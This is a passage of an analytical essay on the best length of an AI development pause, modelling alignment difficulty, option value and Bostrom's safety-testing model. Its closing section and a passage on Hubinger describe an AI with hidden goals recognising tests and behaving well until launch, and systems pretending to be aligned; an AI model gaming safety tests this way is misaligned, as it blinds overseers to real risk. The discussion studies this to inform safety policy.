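The philosopher Will MacAskill and Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, have argued about this. Dai had written that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one danger besides AI takeover would probably remain unsolved. He gave three examples. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness. AI may favor concentrated power in a way that has no good remedy. Protecting people from manipulation by AI may require progress on how philosophy itself works, which he expects to take decades.

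MacAskill objected to the framing. He favors slowing down, especially pausing at about human-level AI, but he thinks we should estimate how much a pause improves the expected outcome, not whether it reduces every problem to an acceptable level. He considers a "software-only intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself through better software without more hardware. He thinks the value of extending that period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length, so going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from one decade to two. Since the first extension adds six months and the second adds ten years, the first gains at least 20 times as much per year of delay. It is also much easier to achieve.

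He thinks returns diminish faster than that. He says most research problems work this way, and the gain is capped because nobody can do better than solving the problem completely. A short slowdown also keeps people from being taken by surprise and gives society time to prepare for what follows. He sees no reason to expect the opposite pattern, in which small pauses do very little, especially when nobody knows how hard the problems are. Cotton-Barratt's argument supports him on this last point, because spreading belief over many orders of magnitude produces logarithmic returns.

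The ceiling guarantees that returns diminish eventually, but they could still increase for the first ten or twenty years.

Dai replied that his original point did not depend on the shape of the curve, then gave three reasons why returns might increase, or at least diminish more slowly. The most precise is that a near-optimal future may require solving several problems correctly. He compared f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), the chance of solving one problem after x units of time, with f(x)^4, the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent.

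| x | One problem, f | Gain from the last ten units | Four problems, f⁴ | Gain from the last ten units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 6.3% | |
| 10 | 75.0% | 25.0 points | 31.6% | 25.4 points |
| 20 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 58.6% | 27.0 points |
| 30 | 93.8% | 6.3 points | 77.2% | 18.6 points |
| 40 | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 88.1% | 10.8 points |
| 50 | 98.4% | 1.6 points | 93.9% | 5.8 points |

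With four problems, the second ten units add slightly more than the first, but marginal returns peak at x = 10 and then fall. With two problems, returns never increase, and with more than four the peak moves later only slowly, to 20 for eight problems and 30 for sixteen. These peaks come when the overall chance of success is about a third, so this argument implies increasing returns only for someone who starts out very pessimistic. Its larger effect is to keep later years valuable. The third ten units add 18.6 percentage points to the chance of success with four problems and 6.3 with one, which favors a longer pause even where returns are diminishing.

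It also depends on the problems being separate and on each failure destroying most of the future's value. If one insight would solve several of the problems, the curve moves back toward f. If each failure destroys only a quarter of the value, the gains from solving the four problems add instead of multiplying, and returns diminish exactly as they do for a single problem.

Dai's next reason is human intelligence enhancement. During a long pause, each generation of enhanced people to reach adulthood could greatly speed up the research, making later years more productive than earlier ones. But this wouldn't help during a five-year pause, and the difficulty of the enhancement is also uncertain.

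His last reason is that humanity might cross a threshold of good judgment, where people understand enough to choose a near-optimal policy, such as continuing the pause until the risk is acceptable. The final effort needed to reach that threshold would be extremely valuable. Such thresholds may well exist, but nobody knows where this one lies, and averaging over its possible locations smooths it out, just as it does for D. Returns then increase up to the most likely location and diminish beyond it, so the argument works only if there is reason to think the threshold is decades away rather than within the first year or two.

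The two also disagree about what can raise productivity without a pause. MacAskill would prepare AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and persuade decision makers to pay attention to the results. Dai thinks this could backfire badly, because human judgment is the only available test of progress on such problems, and satisfying that judgment may be easier for an AI than making real progress.

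MacAskill and Dai disagree largely because they start from different assumptions. MacAskill considers a transition that might last months, so doubling its length would add only months of delay. Dai considers problems that philosophers have failed to solve over decades, where the outcome depends on whichever problem is solved worst. For the narrower risk of an AI takeover, MacAskill's view seems the better default, unless safety requires several separate breakthroughs that are each still unlikely.

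### Published estimates of difficulty

The best-known attempt to picture the difficulty distribution is a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial through building the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that little evidence so far rules out alignment being as hard as Apollo, though he is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

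Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) refines Olah's scale by asking which technique would be enough. At level 1, powerful systems are safe with no special effort. At level 2, training on human feedback is enough, and at level 6 developers also need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the basis of all current leading systems, and level 10 means that alignment is impossible. Martin placed the methods then applied to leading models between levels 2 and 3. The scale ranks the levels but doesn't measure how much harder each is than the last, and he suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. A risk curve requires an estimate of how many years each level would take, as well as its probability.

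Person-years come closer to a usable measure of difficulty. In one rough tally from early 2026, steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to and including Apollo took about 3.5 million. By the same count, AI safety has taken 3,600 to 27,000 since 2001. The tally also includes a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done, which implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. With 5,000 full-time researchers (an invented figure), the rest of the work would take 3 to 49 years.

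These figures rest on weak evidence. The person-year counts are rough estimates from language models, and two models working from much the same data gave ranges for AI safety that did not always overlap. The fraction done is one person's impression of recent progress. Person-years may also be the wrong unit. By the same tally, people have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, fewer than on steam engine safety, because few people are able to work on it and money can't quickly change that.

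Another measure, sometimes called the alignment tax, is the time humanity would need to build human-level AI if it waited for 95 percent confidence in its safety, divided by the time it will take on the present course. One attempt to translate people's views into this ratio gives about 1 for machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem, 1.1 to 1.5 for the leading companies, and 2 or more for many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An outsider inferred these figures from each group's attitude. The ratio is also an awkward measure of difficulty because the delay it implies depends on how far away human-level AI is. A ratio of 1.5 means a five-year delay if human-level AI is ten years away but a one-year delay if it is two years away, though the problem may be just as hard.

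The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has published something closer to a risk curve. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent if strong international cooperation secures ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The plans in between have one to three years, or two to nine months, of lead time. Political will and spending also differ between the plans, so the drop from 75 to 7 percent can't be attributed to delay alone. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

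Estimates of how much extra effort helps are a matter of intuition. In one online debate about AI companies' safety policies, a participant doubted that a thousandfold increase in effort had much more than a 5 percent chance of turning failure into success, then raised the figure to about 20 percent after more thought. The other side strongly disagreed that so much effort, combined with a pause of many years, would achieve so little. Neither had a difficulty distribution to cite, and the skeptic asked whether any reader knew of one.

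## How the shape of the distribution changes the best length

The best length for a pause depends on the whole distribution of alignment difficulty, so two people who agree that alignment will probably need about five more years of work can still disagree about how long to pause. The cases below use invented beliefs and assume that people learn nothing during the wait, so they are choosing among fixed pauses.

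### The rule for a fixed pause

Let F(T) be the chance that a pause of T years is long enough, which is one minus the risk at launch. Let f(T), the density of the distribution, be the rate at which that chance is rising after T years. Suppose that each year of waiting destroys a fraction c of whatever a successful launch would be worth, and that a failed launch is worth nothing. If success today is worth 1, a pause of T years has an expected value of

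V(T) = e^(−cT) × F(T).

This has the same form as Binder's model, with a yearly loss of value in place of the extinction hazard, so waiting longer helps as long as

f(T)/F(T) > c.

People should launch when f/F falls to c. Gan uses the same comparison to value an extra month of pause.

We divide by F, the chance that the work is already sufficient, because delay loses value only if a launch today would succeed. In that case, a year's delay loses a fraction c of the launch's value, so the expected loss is cF. Another year helps only if the work is not yet sufficient, and the expected gain is f.

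With c at 2.5 percent, someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that existing methods are enough should wait another year only if it would add at least two percentage points to that chance. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should wait even if the year would add only a quarter of a point. Pessimists should accept much slower progress because they have less to lose by waiting.

The 2.5 percent death rate is Bostrom's assumption, and the examples use it unless stated otherwise. V leaves out the years people live during the pause, which add little when a successful launch is worth 1,400 years to each survivor.

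The rule picks out one best pause only if f/F crosses c once. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) collects the conditions for this. The ratio f/F is the slope of ln F, so it falls steadily whenever the graph of ln F bends downward, a property called log-concavity. Any distribution whose density only falls has this property, since f shrinks while F grows. The lognormal has it too, although its density first rises and then falls. The arc-sine distribution is one of the listed exceptions. Its density is high at both ends of its range and low in the middle, and its f/F falls and then rises again. Someone who thinks alignment is either nearly solved or very far off has beliefs with roughly that density.

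### Three beliefs with the same median

Consider three people who all give even odds that five years of work will be enough.

- The first has an exponential distribution. As long as alignment remains unsolved, each year brings a 13 percent chance of solving it.
- The second has a log-uniform distribution from three months to 100 years, in which every doubling of the work is equally likely to be the one that suffices.
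- The third has a lognormal distribution, a hump on the logarithmic scale, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the probability lies between three and eight years.

| Belief | f/F after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.9% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 13.6 years | 15% |
| Log-uniform | 6.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 10.7 years | 37% |
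| Lognormal | 31.9% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 10.7 years | 6% |

In all three cases, the best delay is more than twice the median of five years. Launching after five years would mean a 50 percent risk, and the next few years of work reduce that risk fast enough to be worth the delay.

The second and third people should both choose 10.7 years, but the second launches at six times the third's risk. Another year would gain either of them little, the third because the work is very probably finished under the lognormal belief, and the second because the remaining 37 percent of the log-uniform belief is spread thinly over the next 90 years. The best plan is worth 0.72 to the third person and only 0.48 to the second. Two experts who both recommend "about eleven years" may therefore disagree widely about how likely the launch is to be safe.

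Waiting until the risk falls to a fixed level gives very different lengths for the three beliefs. Getting it down to 10 percent takes 9.5 years under the lognormal belief, 16.6 under the exponential and 55 under the log-uniform. For the second person, the 55-year wait is worth 0.23, less than half as much as launching after 10.7 years with a 37 percent risk. Whether a 37 percent risk of catastrophe could ever be acceptable is a question about values, and this formula builds in an answer by treating a catastrophe as no worse than losing the benefits of success.

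The tie at 10.7 years is also a coincidence, because it depends on how much is lost with each year of delay. If waiting loses 0.8 percent a year, close to the share of the world's population that now dies annually, the best pauses are 21 years for the exponential belief, 27 for the log-uniform and 14 for the lognormal. If it loses 0.1 percent a year, they are 36, 100 and 20. When waiting loses little, the remote possibilities in the long tail become worth waiting for, so people who differ only about the tail recommend very different lengths.

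### How much spread matters

The distributions in the next table are all lognormal with a five-year median and differ only in how spread out they are. The left column gives the range that holds about two-thirds of the probability.

| Middle two-thirds | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 5 years | 5.0 years | 0% |
| 3.9 to 6.4 years | 8.3 years | 2% |
| 3.0 to 8.2 years | 10.7 years | 6% |
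| 1.8 to 13.6 years | 12.6 years | 18% |
| 8 months to 37 years | 11.2 years | 34% |
| 3 months to 100 years | 9.0 years | 42% |

A little uncertainty makes the best pause longer, because a few extra years are enough to protect against the chance that the work takes somewhat longer than expected. A lot of uncertainty makes it shorter again, because the harder cases would take so long that a few more years hardly help. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is therefore doesn't by itself justify a longer fixed pause. From the second row to the last, the best length varies only between about 8 and 13 years, while the risk at launch rises from 2 percent to 42 percent.

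The best length also depends on whether researchers can tell if the work already done has solved the problem. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the field imagined earlier has done 10 years' worth of work on a problem that needs between 1 and 1,000. If nobody can tell whether the problem is already solved, the best fixed pause is 4.8 years, which lowers the risk only from 67 percent to 61. If researchers are sure that they don't have a solution yet, the best pause is 23 years, ending in a launch at 74 percent risk. They wait longer in the second case because a launch today would certainly fail, so they lose nothing by waiting at first. But researchers who can tell today that they lack a solution could probably also tell later that they have found one, so they would do better to drop the fixed pause and launch when that happens.

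### If no pause would ever be enough

Some people think that alignment may be impossible, at least for the kind of AI that companies now build. Let q be the probability that no amount of work would suffice, and let H(T), with density h(T), be the chance that T years are enough if the problem has a solution. Then F(T) = (1 − q) × H(T) and f(T) = (1 − q) × h(T). The factor 1 − q cancels from f/F, so q doesn't affect the best length of the pause.

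Someone with the exponential belief above should therefore pause for 13.6 years whether they are certain that alignment is solvable or think there is a 50 percent chance that it is. The risk at launch is 15 percent in the first case and 58 percent in the second. But the added risk comes from cases where waiting can't help, so it gives no reason to wait longer.

The cancellation is exact only because V ignores the years before launch. Those years matter if alignment is impossible, since each one is then a year of life that people would otherwise have lost. With Bostrom's full formula for expected remaining life, where m₀ and m₁ are again the death hazards before and after a successful launch, the best pause satisfies

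m₀H(T) − h(T) = m₁/(1 − q).

For the exponential belief this gives the following lengths.

| Chance that alignment is solvable | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 14.0 years |
| 10% | 16.0 years |
| 5% | 19.7 years |
| 3% | 35.5 years |
| below 2.9% | never launch |

As the chance of a solution, 1 − q, falls, the best pause barely lengthens until that chance is very small, and then it lengthens without limit. The left side of the equation can never exceed m₀, so no launch date satisfies it once 1 − q falls to m₁/m₀, which is 40/1400 or about 2.9 percent. The choice between launching now and never launching has the same cutoff. Just above it, launching after the best pause is barely better than never launching. At a 3 percent chance, waiting 35.5 years and then launching gives people 40.7 expected years, against 40 if nobody ever launches.

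*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the 2026 forum essay that supplied the person-year tally of safety work, claims that a pause would be the only rational course if there were clear evidence that alignment is impossible or about as hard as P versus NP. On Bostrom's figures, the claim about impossibility is right if "clear" means more than 97 percent sure and "pause" means a permanent ban. A 50 percent chance that alignment is impossible does not justify a longer fixed pause than certainty that it is solvable.

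A very hard but solvable problem differs from an unsolvable one because a long enough pause would allow time to solve it. Suppose that half the probability stays with the exponential belief and the other half goes to a problem that takes exactly 50 years. A pause of 13.6 years is then worth 0.302 and a pause of 50 years is worth 0.286. The shorter pause is slightly better, but if the chance of a 50-year problem rises above about 53 percent, the best length jumps from under 14 years to 50.

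### Beliefs with two peaks

The jump is easiest to see when all the probability sits at two points. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that existing methods are already enough and a 40 percent chance that alignment needs exactly 20 more years. Launching now is worth 0.600. Waiting 20 years makes success certain but reduces its value to e^(−0.5), or 0.607, so waiting is better. If the 60 percent becomes 62, launching now is worth 0.620 and is the better choice. The best delay falls from 20 years to zero because of a change of two percentage points, which is far smaller than anyone could justify with evidence.

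A compromise between no pause and a 20-year pause is worse than either. A ten-year pause is worth 0.467, because it still fails if alignment needs 20 years and delays the benefits if alignment needs none. A 19-year pause is worth 0.373. Pausing for eight years, the average difficulty in this case, is worth 0.491.

The f/F rule is local, like Binder's condition, and gives the wrong answer here. The first year of waiting has no chance of producing a solution, so f is zero and the rule favors launching at once, because it does not account for the gain in year 20.

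The best length also jumps when the probability is spread out instead of placed at exact points. For example, the distribution could have two lognormal humps, one centered on 1 year and mostly between 7 and 20 months, the other centered on 20 years and mostly between 16 and 24 years. The best pause is then 24 years if the early hump has 55 percent of the probability, but 3 years if it has 56 percent.

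At the odds where the best plan switches between launching now and waiting 20 years, the two plans are worth almost the same, so someone who misjudges the odds by a point or two loses little by this measure. But the plans involve different kinds of loss. Launching now carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting 20 years avoids it, but at Bostrom's death rate about 39 percent of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of ordinary deaths has a clear reason to wait, unless a test can show which case is real.

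Cotton-Barratt argues for a single peak but makes an exception for people who have distinct ideas about how the task is likely to be completed, and some people have such ideas about alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* separates the failures that developers can already detect and train away, which Hubinger expects them to handle, from harder problems they have not yet met. These include supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check, and training AI systems on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, which could select for systems that seek power and pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this second problem a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, and almost two years later still considered it the most concerning route to misaligned goals. Someone who accepts this view could reasonably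 put one peak near the present, in case the harder problems never appear, and another far away.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* favors a smoother distribution. It argues that safety in most fields comes from adding precautions until the result is safe enough, and that alignment probably resembles nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where success can depend on a single hard discovery. Its author doesn't rule out that alignment needs such a discovery, but finds it somewhat implausible that the problem is like P versus NP. On this view, each further year of work makes some difference, and the distribution has no wide gap. This disagreement about how safety research works greatly affects how long a pause should be, and an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't capture it.

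A late peak can also come from an alignment method that is slow but certain to work. If the person with the log-uniform belief learns of such a method, waiting for it beats the 10.7-year pause only if it would finish within about 29 years. If it needs 40 years, the best plan is still to launch after 10.7 years with a 37 percent risk.

### Unsure of today's risk, or of the speed of research

If everyone agrees on a steady rate of research, the best length for a fixed pause depends only on the average of today's risk. This also holds when progress comes in a burst, as in Bostrom's model of safety testing. In that model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and safety work then reduces all seven risks by the same proportion.

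Let S(t) be the value of a launch at time t that succeeds and L(t) the value of one that fails. If the risk is p, the expected value is

(1 − p) × S(t) + p × L(t).

This is linear in p, so averaging it over the seven cases gives the same result as using the average risk, which starts at 50 percent. Someone who is completely unsure which of the seven cases is true should therefore choose the same fixed pause as someone who knows the risk is 50 percent.

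If AGI is available now and progress is 5 percent a year after the initial burst, a planner who can't find out the true risk pauses for 1.3 years. A planner who knew the risk would pause for 3.6 months if it were 5 percent and 6.3 years if it were 80 percent, so the 1.3-year pause is too long for some risks and too short for others.

Bostrom's assumption that people are averse to risk doesn't change this. It affects how much they value a long life compared with a short one, and so changes S and L, but the expected value is still linear in p. But the result fails for people who mind not knowing the odds and want to guard against the worst case. Planning for a 99 percent risk would mean pausing for at least 6.3 years.

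Uncertainty about the speed of research has a different effect because the risk at launch is not linear in the rate at which risk falls. Suppose today's risk is 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.05 or 0.5 a year, with equal chance, as in the earlier comparison of averaged curves. The loss from delay is again 2.5 percent a year.

| What people know about the rate | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
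| It is 0.5 | 4.7 years | 5% |
| It is 0.05 | 8.1 years | 33% |
| It is 0.275, the average | 6.5 years | 8% |
| It is 0.05 or 0.5, equally likely | 5.1 years | 21% |

When the planner doesn't know how fast research reduces risk, the best pause is shorter than it would be if the rate were known to equal its average, and the risk at launch is more than twice as high. After about five years, little risk remains if research is fast, and each extra year removes too little risk if research is slow, so the planner has little reason to continue the pause in either case.

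A planner who used the average rate would pause for 6.5 years. This error in length is small, lowering the plan's expected value from 0.693 to 0.688. The error in estimated safety is much larger, because the planner would expect to launch at 8 percent risk when the true figure is 19 percent.

If the starting risk and the rate at which it falls are correlated, the average starting risk is no longer enough to determine the best pause. In the earlier example, the risk either starts at 10 percent and falls at a rate of 0.5 a year or starts at 90 percent and falls at a rate of 0.05. The average starting risk is still 50 percent, but the best pause rises from 5.1 to 6.7 years and the risk at launch from 21 to 32 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the harder problem, on which 6.7 years of research makes little progress.

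## Waiting for evidence

All the pauses considered so far have a length fixed at the start. During a real pause, researchers would solve some problems and get stuck on others, and testers would find faults in the systems they examined or find none. People who can respond to this evidence need a rule that makes the launch depend on what they learn, so they can't know the launch date in advance.

### What a test is worth

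In the earlier invented example of a belief with two peaks, there is a 60 percent chance that existing methods are already enough (the easy case) and a 40 percent chance that alignment needs 20 more years (the hard case). At a loss of 2.5 percent a year, launching now was worth 0.600 and waiting 20 years was worth 0.607.

Now suppose a perfect test could show today which case is real. People would launch at once in the easy case and wait 20 years in the hard one, which is worth

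0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.607 = 0.843.

The test raises the value of the best plan by 0.236, from 0.607 to 0.843, a gain of more than a third. Delaying the whole plan by 13 years would cancel that gain, so if alignment research stops during testing, it makes sense to accept up to 13 years of extra delay to get the test. If research continues, a result at any time before year 20 beats the fixed wait, because the launch comes sooner in the easy case and no later in the hard one.

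Real tests sometimes give wrong results. Suppose systems pass 90 percent of the time in the easy case and 30 percent in the hard case, and people launch after a pass and wait 20 years after a failure.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, so launch now | 54% chance, worth 1 | 12% chance, worth 0 |
| Fail, so wait 20 years | 6% chance, worth 0.607 | 28% chance, worth 0.607 |

This plan is worth 0.746, so the imperfect test justifies about 8 years of extra delay, or 12 if research continues during the delay. The plan has a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent for launching now and zero for waiting 20 years regardless.

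The test is useful only if its result can change the decision. Waiting 20 years is worth 0.607 in both cases, so people should launch only if they think the chance of the easy case is above 61 percent. For someone who starts at 60 percent, a pass raises that chance to 82 percent and a failure lowers it to 18 percent. Someone who starts at 95 percent would still be at 73 percent after a failure and should launch either way. Someone who starts at 25 percent would reach only 50 percent after a pass and should wait either way. Neither should give up any time for this test, which is useful only to people who start between about 34 and 92 percent.

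Evidence can also come from the research itself, if researchers can recognize a solution when they find one. The next table compares the best fixed pause with launching as soon as the problem is solved, for the three earlier beliefs that give even odds of success within five years.

| Belief | Best fixed pause | Its value | Value of launching when solved | Average wait under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
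| Lognormal | 10.7 years | 0.72 | 0.87 | 5.7 years |
| Exponential | 13.6 years | 0.60 | 0.85 | 7.2 years |
| Log-uniform | 10.7 years | 0.48 | 0.75 | 16.6 years |

The gain is largest for the log-uniform belief, which is the most spread out. Being able to respond to evidence makes the average wait longer under this belief, because people who know that the problem is still unsolved have no reason to launch at 10.7 years.

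The rule, to launch when the problem is solved, is also the same in every row. People whose beliefs about difficulty lead to very different fixed pauses could all agree to it, though they would expect different waits. The values in the table are upper limits because nobody can be certain that a method will work on a superhuman system.

### Option value

Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when the development can't be undone and its future benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Both found that leaving the land alone for now has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses, because it keeps open the choice of developing later, when people know more. This is called *option value*,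 or *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. People choose in the first period whether to develop, and learn the true benefits at the start of the second. Let D be the second-period benefit of developed land and W the benefit of wild land, both unknown at first. The option value is

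E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]),

where E stands for the average over what people might learn. The first term is the average result of choosing after the uncertainty is gone, and the second is the best result of choosing beforehand. The difference can't be negative, because someone who chooses later can always make the choice they would have made earlier. In the example with the perfect test, it is 0.843 − 0.607.

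Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies the same idea to companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. The widget sells for 100 today, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with equal odds. At a 10 percent interest rate the factory is worth 1,100 on average, so building it now yields an average profit of 100. If the company waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen. It then makes 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth 295 today. Waiting is therefore worth 195 more than building now, and a manager who looked only at the average profit from building now would build too early.

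Fisher shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent. In both, the option to wait has value only if people learn something by waiting and are free to act on it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule, which is to commit only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that the models also assume information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. Some evidence about AI, however, may come only from using it.

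People often summarize this work as advice to wait when an act is irreversible. Launching a superhuman AI is about as irreversible as an act can be, but the advice gives weaker support for a long pause here because the losses from waiting are irreversible too. On Bostrom's figures, 2.5 percent of the people now alive die during each year of delay, and a later launch can't bring them back. In Arrow and Fisher's case, land left undeveloped in the first period can still be developed in the second.

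In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through a problem in which both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses. A government can spend $2 billion on a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant, and it can't recover the money. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year now. After ten years the government will learn whether the damage will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal odds. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting at once, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and then deciding is better by $87 million, since there is a 50 percent chance of never having to spend the money. This assumes that 2 percent of the pollution disappears naturally each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage done during the wait is harder to undo, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

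The case for waiting also depends on how much the government might regret having acted. When Pindyck widens the gap between the two possible damages to $0 and $40, keeping the same average, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The increase comes entirely from the low-damage outcome, in which the government would regret spending the money.

For AI, the counterpart is the chance that launching now would be a catastrophe. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of the easy case in the earlier example, and a perfect test will be ready in a few years while research continues. The test is worth waiting up to 2.8 years for at an annual loss of 2.5 percent, and up to 12 years at 0.8 percent. The launch is equally irreversible in both cases, so the length of the wait can't be determined from irreversibility without an estimate of the annual loss.

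A rival can also end a state's option to wait by launching first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the theory of investment options to model two states racing to deploy AGI, but it leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research. Each state's option is presumably worth less the more likely the other is to launch first.

### Bostrom's model of safety testing

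Bostrom makes the most detailed attempt to include evidence in a timing model. He separates the effect of safety work on how dangerous a system is from its effect on how well people understand that danger. His earlier models combine these two benefits in one rate.

The model starts when AGI exists. The planner again treats the seven risk levels from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely, and safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, the planner runs a test. The system's chance of failing equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time.

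Tests are rare on this schedule. If progress after the burst is 5 percent a year, the first five come after roughly 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years, 6 years and almost 17 years.

After each test the planner revises the odds with Bayes' rule. After a pass, the planner multiplies the probability of each risk level by the chance of passing at that level, and after a failure, by the chance of failing. The planner then rescales the results to add up to one. By the first test every level has fallen by a fifth, so the 50 percent level now means a risk of 40 percent. The table shows the calculation for that test.

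| Starting risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| After a pass | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| After a failure | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 14% | 23% | 27% | 28% |

The average risk is 40 percent before the test, 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. After a second test five months later, it is 13 percent if the system passed both and 56 percent if it failed both.

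Bostrom finds the best rule by *backward induction*, which means working backward from the last date in the model. At that date, the planner can only take the value of launching. One step earlier (a step is 0.05 years, or about 18 days), the planner compares the value of launching with the value of waiting, which is already known from the later step, averaged over possible test results. The larger of the two becomes the value for that date and set of beliefs, and the calculation moves back another step. By the time it reaches the start, it has produced a decision to launch or wait for every date and set of beliefs.

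With AGI available now and 5 percent safety progress after the burst, a system whose true starting risk is 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, and a system whose true starting risk is 99 percent launches after 8.9 years. A planner who knew the risk exactly would launch the safer system at once and the riskier one after 6.3 years. Bostrom also compares the rule with the choice of a planner who starts from the same beliefs but gets no tests. The next table counts launch dates from the arrival of AGI, and its second column gives the rate of safety progress before AGI and after the burst.

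| AGI arrives in | Progress a year | Launch without tests | Launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 years | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
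| 10 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing lengthens the average pause in half of the scenarios and shortens it in the other half. In the second row, testing also raises the average risk at launch, because launching two years sooner is worth slightly more than the lost safety. Expected utility rises in every scenario because the planner can use the evidence or ignore it.

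Bostrom describes the seven risks as those at the moment AGI arrives, but his results fit only if they are the risks of launching today, which any work before AGI then reduces. The first two pauses without tests, 3.9 and 6.3 years, also look too long. The seven risks average 50 percent, and his earlier results for a known risk of 50 percent are pauses of 1.3 and 4.1 years. On his stated assumptions, these shorter pauses are worth about 1 percent more than the longer ones, so the tests in those two rows probably add closer to 2 percent than 3.

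Either way the gains are small. Bostrom attributes this mainly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests would also help researchers decide what to work on. In the last rows, tests can also reveal little because twenty years of progress at 10 percent a year has already brought the average risk down to 6 percent before the first test.

A larger reason is that these tests can reveal only the odds. Under the same assumptions, in the first row's scenario, a planner who learned the exact risk level on the first day would gain only about 4 percent in expected utility over the best fixed pause. Someone who knows the risk is 50 percent still has to gamble. The perfect test in the two-peaked example shows whether the launch would succeed, and it raises the value of the best plan by 39 percent. Which kind of test is more realistic depends on what a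 50 percent risk means. If the system is either aligned or not and people just can't tell, a good enough test could in principle settle the question, and Bostrom's model understates the value of evidence.

### Tests that mislead and results that people ignore

Bostrom's tests are good at separating clearly terrible systems from the rest, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so someone who starts with even odds between them is only 53 percent sure of the safer one after a pass. Ten straight passes would raise that to 76 percent, if the risks stayed the same throughout. The difference matters a great deal to the decision because, with progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold for launching in Bostrom's basic formula is 19 percent, which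 lies between the two risks.

Gaming is a more serious problem. In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous systems fail tests most often. But a capable system with hidden goals might recognize a test and behave well until after launch, so the most dangerous systems could pass as often as the safe ones. Suppose this happens with the imperfect test in the two-peaked example, so that hard cases pass 90 percent of the time instead of 30, and nobody realizes. People would think the plan had a 12 percent chance of catastrophe when the real figure was 36 percent. The plan would be worth 0.601, slightly less than waiting 20 years with no test.

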